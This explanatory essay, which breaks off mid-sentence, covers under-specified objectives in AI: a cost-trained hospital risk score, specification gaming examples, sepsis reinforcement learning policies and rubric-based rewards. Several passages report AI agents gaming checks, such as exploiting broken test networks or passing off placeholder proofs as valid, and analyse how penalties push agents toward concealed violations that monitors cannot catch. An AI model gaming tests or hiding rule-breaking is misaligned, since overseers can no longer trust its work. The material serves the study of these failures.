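# Under-specified objectives in medicine, research and creative work, and which AI solutions people can judge

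## What it means for an objective to be under-specified

An objective is under-specified when many different outcomes satisfy it equally well and some of them are unwanted. "Keep these patients alive" and "write a good story" are both under-specified. People give each other instructions like these all the time and mostly get what they meant, because the listener fills in the rest. With an AI system, developers turn the loose goal into something a computer can score, and the system searches for whatever scores highest. That search doesn't account for anything the developers forgot or had no way to measure. Today's language models have learned a good deal of the common sense that a human listener relies on, but training still adjusts them towards a score, and results that nobody asked for can still score highly.

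The trouble is older than language models, and one of its best-documented cases involves no agent at all.

### A hospital score trained on cost

Health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to pick out the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs and outputs of one widely used product and the quantity its makers had trained it to predict, a combination outsiders seldom get. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

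The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs but not race, to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred everyone above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. The stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much money the health system would spend on each patient in the following year.

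This choice was reasonable, since sicker patients do cost more on average. The software also predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and at any given score they had more severe diabetes, hypertension and anaemia. Their costs were similar despite this because Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues trace the difference to barriers in reaching care and to Black patients' interactions with the health system once they get there. As Kusner and Loftus (2020) observe in *The long road to fairer algorithms*,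 treatment that a patient cannot get is cheap by definition. Even a perfect predictor of cost would therefore have given Black patients lower scores, on average, than equally ill White patients.

The figure most often used to show how many people this affected comes from the abstract of *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which reports that remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. It is the result of a simulation that swaps healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups are equally ill at the margin. The simulation uses illnesses recorded in the year the score is meant to predict, so no real predictor could match it. Training new predictors on the same data with different targets was a more practical test, and it showed a smaller but still large effect.

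| Target of training | Black share of the top 3% by risk | Share of all costs in that group | Share of active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Planners could have defended any of the three targets, but one target put nearly twice as many Black patients at the top of the list as another.

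Doctors could check patients' records and correct the ranking, but they made only a small part of the correction that a better target would have made. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random from each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health from each band would have given 26.9%. These comparisons are rough because they leave out administrative and personal factors that also affect enrolment.

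Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. Changing the target to combine predicted health with predicted cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the release of such a fix as a plan for a future version. Within days of publication, the heads of New York State's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business makes the product, Impact Pro. According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they told the company to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*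 quotes their charge that reliance on past spending appeared to "inherently prioritize white patients". UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

Researchers have continued to study the case. In 2024 *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examined how the choice of input data, as well as the target, changes who gets selected. In 2025 *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested AEquity, a method that can flag the biased cost target and help choose a fairer one using 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available. Federal rules have changed less. According to *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC* (Blumenthal, 2025), the US Medicare agency proposed guardrails on private Medicare insurers' use of AI in December 2024 but left them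 out of the final rule in April 2025. Those guardrails concerned a related use of AI, not this score.

### Proxies, rewards and overseers

The hospital used next year's spending as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the thing that matters. Some proxy is hard to avoid, since health has no single precise measure. The specification gap is the difference between what the stated objective rewards and what its designers want. A rough measure of the gap here is that, at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had on average one more chronic illness than White patients with the same score. The industry's own checks were poorly suited to revealing the gap. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used risk algorithms, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so the test left out health just as the training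 objective had.

The hospital software only made predictions, whereas an AI agent takes actions. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A specification gap is more dangerous in an agent because the policy can lead it into exactly those situations where earning reward does not achieve the goal. Reward hacking means earning a high score without achieving what the designers meant the score to measure.

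*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples of such behaviour. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face. A weaker learning algorithm might never have found this trick and might have ended up closer to what the researchers wanted. The paper therefore argues that specifying a task correctly matters more as learning algorithms improve.

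The overseer, the person or group responsible for judging and correcting an agent's work, has to notice the flipped block. Several people or groups at the hospital could have filled this role, but the doctors among them saw one patient at a time. This kind of specification gap shows up only when someone compares scores with illnesses across thousands of patients.

### Recognising a solution and evaluating it

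A solution is recognisable if an overseer who is shown it can tell whether it is an acceptable answer to the problem. It is evaluable if the overseer can judge its quality correctly with a stated amount of time and help. A doctor who looks at a name on the programme's list can often recognise that this patient is sick enough to belong there. Judging whether the whole list is better than another of the same length requires evaluation, which the doctor can't do by looking at single names. The time and help must be stated because they affect whether a solution is evaluable. The hospital's ranking was evaluable with a large dataset and a research team, but not in an ordinary clinic.

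Much of modern AI training rests on the hope that judging a result is easier than specifying it. Nobody can write a complete formula for a good summary or a good backflip, but people can recognise one, so developers collect human judgements and train the system on those. Krakovna and colleagues agree that judging is often easier, but they give a counterexample in which the evaluator's judgement became a proxy for the real goal. A simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it looked as if it was holding the object.

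So two questions sort the outputs of an agent: do its designers want this result, and can the overseer tell?

| | The overseer can tell | The overseer cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted** | The arm picks up the red block and sets it on the blue one | Move 37, a surprising and pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, at the moment of play |
| **Unwanted** | The arm flips the red block over | The hand hovers in front of the camera |

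AI safety work reasonably focuses most on the bottom right cell, since errors there go uncorrected. The top right cell matters too, because an overseer who rejects whatever looks strange loses the results that made a capable system worth having. Move 37 surprised expert players, and a cautious human overseer might well have vetoed it. An overseer can't tell from surprise alone which cell a result is in. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped block at opposite ends of one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and concede that they have no objective way of telling such solutions apart.

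### When optimising part of a goal damages the rest

An incomplete objective could be harmless if the system improved the things the objective mentions and left everything else unchanged. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a model that shows when this condition fails.

In the model, a person cares about L features of the world, called attributes. A state of the world is a list of numbers s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each of them. Shared resources limit the feasible states to those with C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with each attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person must act through a robot, which can take instructions about only some of the attributes. The person gives the robot a proxy utility function over those attributes, and the robot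 moves through feasible states, increasing the proxy's value until it approaches the highest the constraint allows.

The first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If one of them were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and put the freed resources into an attribute the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled. The robot lowers the unmentioned attributes because they hold the remaining resources, not out of hostility.

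The second theorem gives the exact condition under which this is guaranteed to do harm. Suppose that for every level of utility u, however low, the set of feasible states at least as good as u is compact (closed and bounded). Then optimising any proxy that rises with its own attributes but omits others will eventually bring utility down to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Without compactness, harm is not guaranteed. Loosely, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The theorem covers every choice of attributes to mention and every optimisation method that meets the model's conditions.

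Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only the first two. Take starting values of 3, 3, 6 and 6, chosen here for illustration, which give a utility of 18. If the system raises the first two attributes evenly at the expense of the others, it passes through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility reaches its maximum of 20. An observer who checked only during this stretch would report a success. But the proxy can still increase, so the system continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

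The result depends on the model's assumptions. Diminishing returns are the usual reason that trade-offs become harmful, and without them the result can fail. If utility were s₁ + s₂ and the constraint were s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10, a robot could keep exchanging one attribute for the other and utility would stay at 10. The model also assumes that the robot pushes the proxy to its limit, which most deployed systems do not, and that it can always lower one attribute without lowering another. Medicine often violates that last assumption because spending and sickness are linked, and this link kept the hospital's proxy partly accurate and prevented a disaster.

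The same paper proposes two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a true gain. This is difficult because the list of attributes to hold constant is long and nobody has written it down. The second is to let the person intervene at regular intervals, either replacing the proxy or switching the robot off. On its own, this guarantees nothing. The robot could wreck an unmentioned attribute for a negligible gain in the proxy before the first check, so the safest plan is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it changes no attribute more than its gain on the proxy requires.

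The person should then put the attributes with the highest current sensitivity into the proxy. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources it takes up. In the content example the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes come first. At 3, 3, 6 and 6, the proxy was counting the right two attributes. At 5, 5, 5 and 5, all four sensitivities are equal and it is time to stop. Each step improves the outcome as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with the intervals between checks. Combining both remedies, with the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy at each step, leads to the best state.

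Something close to the second remedy works in practice. In *Omokage* (2026), a study of AI agents that write fast programs for graphics chips, one task was to compute the shortest routes between all points of a network. The randomly generated test networks contained so many zero-length links that every shortest distance was zero. Four models exploited this and produced programs 24 to 78 times faster than the theoretical bound. The researchers recorded this as reward hacking and replaced the random networks with delays measured on the real internet. They also revised a second task with a similar loophole, then reran everything. Only one solution to either task then exceeded the bound, by using lower numerical precision.

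But the researchers had a bound to compare against, and a result 78 times past it is easy to notice. Among 67 solutions that had passed the tests, the same study confirmed 56 further bugs, some of which made programs return wrong answers on permitted inputs. These bugs could not be detected from the programs' speed. The interactive remedy assumes that the person can see the whole state at each check, including attributes such as community well-being that were too hard to measure when the objective was written. The person has to judge the result instead of writing the objective.

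### Picking the best-looking answer

Selection can do damage even without training. A common way to get better work from a language model is to ask for several answers and keep the one a reviewer likes most.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of a model's candidate answers contain a flaw the reviewer cannot see, and that every flawed answer looks better than every sound one. The reviewer picks the best-looking of n answers. That answer is sound only if all n are sound, which has probability 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of picking a flawed answer is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 5% for one candidate, 40% for 10 and 92% for 50. The chance rises only because the reviewer is choosing from more candidates, not because the model or the reviewer has got worse.

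The chance of picking a flawed answer depends on how flawed answers look to the reviewer. If they look no better or worse than sound ones, the chance stays at 5% however many candidates there are. If they look worse, more candidates help, because the reviewer picks a flawed answer only when all n are flawed. It is probably more realistic to assume that half of the flaws make an answer look better and the other half don't affect how it looks. The chance is then 24% for 10 candidates and 73% for 50. Even a partial link between hidden flaws and better looks is therefore enough to make choosing from many candidates unreliable. Anyone who relies on this method needs to know how strong that link is, which they can't learn from the overall rate of flaws.

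There is some reason to expect a link, since skipping the hard part of a task is a good way to do well on the rest. *OPAL* (2026) had AI agents rewrite computer-checked mathematical proofs so that they took less computing effort to check. One agent replaced a proof with a placeholder for a missing argument, which left the theorem unproved but meant that checking took almost no computing effort. With automatically enforced rules against such moves, the system accepted 26 of 30 attempts, and all 26 were genuine. Without rules it accepted 27, of which 13 were fabricated, and the apparent median saving was 32.6%, compared with 20.3% under the rules. A manager who looked only at the savings would have chosen the version without rules. Most of the agents' failures were honest, in that the agent finished its work with every sign of having produced a valid result.

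Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of pressure more strongly, because it changes the model so that high-scoring answers become common. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the harm. Let σ be the spread of the proxy's errors on the outputs of a reference policy, and let C limit how far training moves a policy from that reference, measured by chi-squared divergence. Then the proxy can misstate the difference in true value between two policies by at most 2σ√C, and in the worst case the loss does grow in proportion to σ√C. A proxy with small errors on ordinary outputs can therefore be badly wrong once training has moved the policy far enough from the reference.

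### When breaking a rule pays

The flaws described so far are accidents that selection happens to favour. Designers also set explicit rules, such as a ban on touching certain files, and penalise violations. If an agent gains extra reward g by breaking a rule, and the overseer detects the violation with probability p and imposes a penalty F, the agent scores higher on average by breaking the rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, or g > pF. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, the overseer has to catch more than one violation in five before obedience scores better.

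In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), reinforcement learning on task reward alone improved the agents' verified work when they had full authorisation. When their authorisation was restricted, it also increased the number of violations that raised their reward. Adding a fixed penalty for any recorded violation can change which behaviour scores best, as the inequality suggests, but p is zero for a violation that leaves no record, so the penalty doesn't apply to it.

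Raising F is the easiest response, but it can fail for a reason the inequality doesn't cover. *TAP* (2026) examined GRPO, a popular training method that runs a group of attempts at the same task and rates each by its difference from the group's average, divided by the group's spread. Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed equally and one breaks a rule. The attempt that breaks the rule is rated about −2.65 whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000, because a larger penalty also increases the spread. In the paper's experiments with penalties multiplied by 4 and by 8, most episodes in risky settings still ended in a violation, and the agents rarely checked before acting.

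More monitoring raises the remaining variable, p, but a penalty also gives the agent a reason to lower it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) argues that on tasks the agent cannot solve honestly, a penalty favours concealed cheating over open cheating whenever the penalty avoided outweighs the drawbacks of concealment. Extra monitors help only to the extent that they catch violations the others miss. Suppose each monitor catches half of all concealed violations, and no monitor can detect 20% of them. If the monitors are otherwise independent, three together catch 76%, and no number of monitors can catch more than 80%. An agent that can tell which violations are undetectable faces no expected penalty for them, whatever the value of F.

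## Reinforcement learning for treating sepsis

Sepsis is an infection so severe that it damages the body's organs. Alongside antibiotics, intensive care doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to keep blood flowing to the organs. Too little of either can leave the organs without enough blood. Excess fluid can build up in the lungs, and too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke. Doctors disagree about the right doses, and trials have not settled the matter.

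A doctor revises these doses every few hours and may not learn for weeks whether the patient will live. Reinforcement learning suits problems like this, where many small decisions lead to one delayed result. The goal of keeping the patient alive also looks hard to misread.

### From patient records to a policy

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built entirely from past records and described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They started with 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital. They took up to 72 hours of data around the onset of each patient's sepsis and divided it into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables such as age, heart rate and blood test results. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients, called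 states, and the model treats everyone in the same state as interchangeable.

Each action combines a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose. For each step, the researchers recorded the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose, and divided each into five levels, from none to high, giving 25 possible actions. They estimated the transition probability T(s′|s, a) by counting how often patients in state s who received action a moved to each other state s′. They discarded transitions seen fewer than five times, so the policy could only recommend treatments that doctors had already used on similar patients.

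The reward comes at the end of each patient's course. It is +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. From the transition probabilities and the reward, the value of a state follows:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s′|s, a) · [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

The value of a state is the average outcome that follows from its best treatment. The algorithm starts with a random policy, calculates the value of every state under that policy, switches to the action that looks best in each state, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The discount γ is 0.99, so a death 18 steps away counts about 83% as much as an immediate one.

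The final policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In a second, much larger database, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%.

### Scoring a policy without treating anyone

Trying an untested policy on patients would be dangerous, so the researchers estimated from the records how patients would have fared under it. This is called off-policy evaluation. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight:

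w = Π [π_AI(aₜ|sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ|sₜ)]

For each decision in a patient's treatment, the formula divides the probability that the new policy would have chosen the doctor's action by the probability that doctors chose it. The product of these ratios is the patient's weight, and the policy's score is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. Patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends count for a lot, and the rest count for very little.

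The AI Clinician recommends one action per state, so a single disagreement with a patient's doctor would reduce that patient's weight in the policy's score to zero. To avoid this, the researchers evaluated the policy as if it followed its own recommendation 99% of the time. Splitting the other 1% evenly among the remaining 24 actions would give each a probability of 0.01/24. If two patients' treatment then differed in only one decision, and doctors chose both options equally often, the patient whose doctor agreed with the policy would count 0.99 ÷ (0.01/24), or 2,376, times as much as the other. The score can therefore depend on rather few patients, even when the database contains thousands.

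The researchers built 500 versions of the model, kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on held-out Boston patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units elsewhere. Its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Testing on a second database guards against a version that scored best on the first by luck, but not against a bias that both databases share.

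Critics found a sign of such a bias when, by the same method, a policy of never giving either drug usually scored higher than the doctors. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that this policy scores higher, and explained that the calculation discards any patient who received a drug, which leaves the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician cannot have benefited from this, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. That answers the simplest version of the objection, but patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations could still have been healthier in ways the 48 variables do not capture.

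The 2018 paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. This comparison has the same weakness, and its authors acknowledged another in 2019. It averages over each patient's stay, so someone who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

### What the survival reward leaves out

Komorowski and colleagues considered rewarding shorter-term results, such as normal blood pressure, but had good reasons not to. Several trials had found that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival. Experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". Rewarding survival at 90 days prevents that kind of reward hacking.

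The reward still leaves a specification gap. The policy earns +100 whether a patient leaves hospital well or dependent on dialysis. An unnecessary drug, a complication or an extra week on a ventilator doesn't lower the reward if the patient survives. The reward also ignores what the patient wants, which matters most near the end of life. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose treatment had stopped because it was futile, since their doctors were no longer aiming at survival. That removes misleading examples from the training data, but it doesn't help the policy treat a future patient who would rather have comfort than another round of drugs.

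### Reading simulated patients against their notes

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and examined its advice from a physician's perspective. The model contains the probabilities of moving from one patient state to another, so it can also simulate patients. Starting from a real patient's state, the researchers applied the recommended treatment, drew the next state at random using those probabilities, and repeated this until the simulated patient left intensive care, died or reached 20 steps.

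The researchers chose patients in two ways. First, they looked for patient states where the policy recommended aggressive treatment that doctors rarely gave. In 15 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action at most 1% of the time. Patients in one of these states had mostly normal readings. Doctors usually gave them no vasopressor and 30 ml of fluid, about enough to keep a drip open, but the policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor. Second, the researchers ran five simulations for each real patient and looked for starting states where the simulated patients did much better than the real ones. They picked one patient each way and read the full medical notes.

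The first was a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. Twenty hours into her stay, her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both treatments. They then removed fluid with diuretics, and she went home in good condition five days after the operation. The policy recommended restarting both treatments at larger doses, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs. The simulations were also odd. Her simulated blood pressure barely moved in the four-hour step after she received vasopressors, although these drugs act within about half an hour. In two of the five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving them.

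The second patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour. He died after he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. In all five simulations he was alive 90 days later, although no dose of fluid or vasopressor could have treated the tumour.

Two cases prove little, so Ji and colleagues used them as leads and checked the whole dataset. They found three problems.

The first was small samples. In the bypass patient's state, all six patients who had received the recommended action survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who had received the common one, so the model rated the rare action higher. But if both actions had the same true survival rate of 92%, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time, so this is almost no evidence that the rare action is better. Komorowski and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that doctors chose the recommended action more than 5% of the time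 in 513 of the 750 states. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states where doctors chose it least, and found that they did so 1.5% of the time, or about six times per state. Common practice in 99 of those states was to give no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87, and a large dose in 49. These states account for about a quarter of the training data.

The second problem came from cutting off each record after 20 steps. Many patients were still in intensive care at that point, but in the data they moved straight to "survived" or "died". The model had no way to represent a cut-off at step 20, so it spread these sudden endings over earlier steps and predicted that stays would end too soon. An earlier check, reported in the 2019 reply, missed this because simulated courses lasted 14.51 steps on average, close to the real 14.42. However, real stays clustered around a typical length,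 while simulated ones were most often short.

Third, the model often simulated patients being discharged while still on vasopressors. Among courses that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% of simulated ones ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with only 4.9% of real ones. The four-hour time steps may have contributed, because each step records the highest dose even if the drug ran only briefly at the start.

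Trajectory inspection is an early method for finding advice that an overseer can recognise as wrong. It works because the overseer reviews one patient instead of 750 abstract states, and because the patient's notes contain facts that were missing from the model's data. Overseers can't use it to evaluate the whole policy, because cases chosen for being extreme can't give an error rate and the search would never flag a dose that is wrong but looks ordinary. The search would also flag a good treatment that doctors had not yet adopted, which is what the AI Clinician's designers hoped to find. In the bypass patient's case, the notes were enough to tell whether the flagged advice was wrong.

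### Four hazards and a changed reward

An overseer can list dangerous advice in advance instead of looking for surprising advice. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team included safety researchers from the University of York and several of the AI Clinician's original designers. They used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment. They then searched 984,269 data points from the Boston records for patients at risk of each. Blood pressure here means the average over a heartbeat, in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

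| Hazardous action | Patients at risk | Data points at risk | How often doctors took the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Blood pressure 55 or lower, central venous pressure 5 or lower | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid dose | Blood pressure 75 or higher, central venous pressure 15 or higher, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 37.4% |

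In three of the four scenarios, the AI Clinician recommended the hazardous action less often than doctors took it. In the third, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds for low blood pressure, because there is no exact, agreed cutoff.

It is hard to know how much this counts in the AI Clinician's favor. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, probably not always by mistake. Untreated patients tended to be less sick, and some doctors may have tolerated a low reading in someone who was otherwise doing well. Others were treating dying patients whom the exclusion rules had missed. Part of the gap between the doctors and the AI Clinician may therefore reflect things the doctors knew that were not in the records.

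Festor and colleagues changed the reward to subtract 30 points whenever a decision in the training data met the definition of a hazard, and retrained the system. They had found by trial and error that this penalty was enough to change the policy. Doctors had taken one of the four hazardous actions at 21,489 data points. The original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079 and the retrained version at 18,929. They report the 12% reduction from the doctors' figure to the retrained version's, but the change in the reward accounts for only about half of it.

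The size of the penalty may help explain why. If survival still adds 100 points and death still subtracts 100, the two outcomes differ by 200 points. Ignoring the discount, a hazardous action then scores better whenever the model estimates that it raises the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. An estimate based on six patients can easily be that high.

The retrained policy's estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the doctors. On the original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost everyone survives, and 0 would mean that half die. Neither is believable, because about one in five of these patients died within 90 days. The estimates might rank the policies correctly, but they can't be read as predictions about patients.

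The list of hazards also has gaps. The advice for the bypass patient would have passed all four tests. The recommended 848 ml of fluid over four hours is 212 ml an hour, below the 240 ml an hour that counts as a maximum dose, and the recommended vasopressor dose was a fifth of its limit. Festor and colleagues expected to add more scenarios, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure. Inspecting cases is one way to find missing scenarios.

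### Learning the reward from discharge summaries

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, tried to capture what a survival reward leaves out by learning the reward from the summaries doctors write when a patient leaves hospital or dies. A language model read these summaries and scored each patient's course from 1 to 5. Deaths scored 1 if the decline was rapid and perhaps preventable, and 2 if the illness was long or largely irreversible. Survivors scored from 3, for severe unresolved complications, to 5, for a good recovery.

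The researchers then compared patients in pairs. A neural network assigns a reward r to each step of treatment, and a patient's total R is the sum of those rewards. The model takes the probability that patient i had the better course than patient j to be

P(i ≻ j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

For example, if the totals differ by 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the network so that patients with better summaries get higher totals. It gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap in scores and to summaries that contain more information about sepsis. The final cohort had 25,370 intensive care stays.

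Policies trained with this reward were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock than policies trained on outcomes alone, with similar mortality, when evaluated on past records. The results held up on data from outside the original cohort. This reward improves the objective by taking dialysis and slow recovery into account.

A weakness of the new reward is that its 1-to-5 score describes how a patient fared, which depends heavily on how sick they were to begin with. Someone with mild sepsis is likely to score 5 under almost any treatment, so the network may reward whatever doctors usually give to mild cases. The score is also another proxy, since a language model assigns it from a summary. To check the scores, Tan and colleagues had three clinicians independently score 150 summaries. This can show whether the model scores summaries as a doctor would, but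 not whether the treatment caused the recovery.

### Telling a bad objective from bad data

These faults can all produce the same bad dose, but they need different fixes. One way to separate them is to imagine a model that predicts every patient's course perfectly. Any bad advice it still gave would come from the objective.

For the bypass patient, a perfect model would have predicted survival with or without the extra drugs. The reward would then have been the same whether or not the policy treated her needlessly, which is a fault in the objective. The policy favoured treatment because of an estimation error from a sample of six patients. Penalising unnecessary treatment would address the first fault, and a rule against acting on tiny samples would address the second. The lung cancer patient's predicted survival was mainly a data fault, because the model's variables did not include his tumour.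 Even with that corrected, the objective would not have accounted for his choice of comfort care.

Researchers can also introduce faults when they arrange the records in time. Suppose one row of data pairs a patient's average blood pressure from 8:00 to 12:00 with the drugs given in the same four hours. A vasopressor started at 8:15 would already have raised that average. A model trained on such rows would learn that doctors give vasopressors to people with acceptable blood pressure, and that the drug then does little. Changing the reward would not correct this. The bypass patient's simulated blood pressure was similarly unresponsive, though Ji and colleagues did not establish why.

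Even correctly aligned steps can mislead if real decisions don't come at fixed intervals. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested this on a simulator of diabetic patients, where researchers can run a policy and see how it performs. Policies trained on data resampled to fixed intervals did significantly worse when deployed in the simulator, and standard off-policy scores could fail to show the drop. For sepsis, Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that steps of one or two hours gave the best overall performance and stability, which is evidence against the four-hour steps that most of this research adopted from the AI Clinician.

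### Tests with doctors and patients

A good average score can also hide poor advice for the patients who most need help. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system that ranks treatments by the predicted risk of death. It is not a reinforcement learning policy, but researchers score it the same way. On 6,928 past patients, it did better than doctors overall, but its advantage disappeared where the reasonable treatments varied widely.

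The same team then gave complex written cases to 228 critical care physicians, and a panel of five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment. Physicians without advice chose a best-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, and those who saw the system's single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The recommendation was itself a best-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time, so the physicians clearly did not just follow it. When the advice was poor, many chose a neighbouring dose that was better. But they did not recognise all of the bad advice. Seeing a recommendation made them more likely to choose exactly that treatment, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

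Systems that warn of sepsis have been studied more in patient care than systems that recommend treatment. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of one warning system, TREWS, that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, concludes that most of the evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment still comes from past records. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the developers of a newer reinforcement learning system for septic shock also validated it on past records, from nearly 11,000 patients.

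The AI Clinician has moved towards clinical use in stages. Researchers tested how 40 doctors responded to AI advice in a simulated intensive care unit, according to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes an evaluation in working hospitals in which the system's output did not guide care. A second study, XP2, was to run the system in real time for doctors in intensive care. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* describes it as a feasibility test with 64 participants, in preparation for a large randomised trial that would measure whether patients do better. XP2 was due to finish in June 2023, but its registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists its status as unknown and was last updated in February 2023.

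## Medical chat models trained on scoring checklists

A sepsis policy can learn from records of which patients were alive after 90 days, but a chatbot conversation that starts with "My baby has a fever" leaves no such record. The developer wants an answer that is accurate, safe, complete and short enough to act on, and what that means depends on the question. Many developers now write these requirements into a rubric, a checklist of points that an answer gains or loses marks for, and train the model to score highly on it. They also use rubrics to train models to write essays and fiction.

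### From checklist to reward

Each question has its own rubric. The model being trained (the policy) writes several answers without seeing the rubric. A second language model, called the verifier, checks whether each answer meets each rubric item. The training program adds up the marks and uses the total as the reward for reinforcement learning.

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, scores answers in the same way. It contains 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and some items carry negative points for things an answer should not do. The score for one answer is

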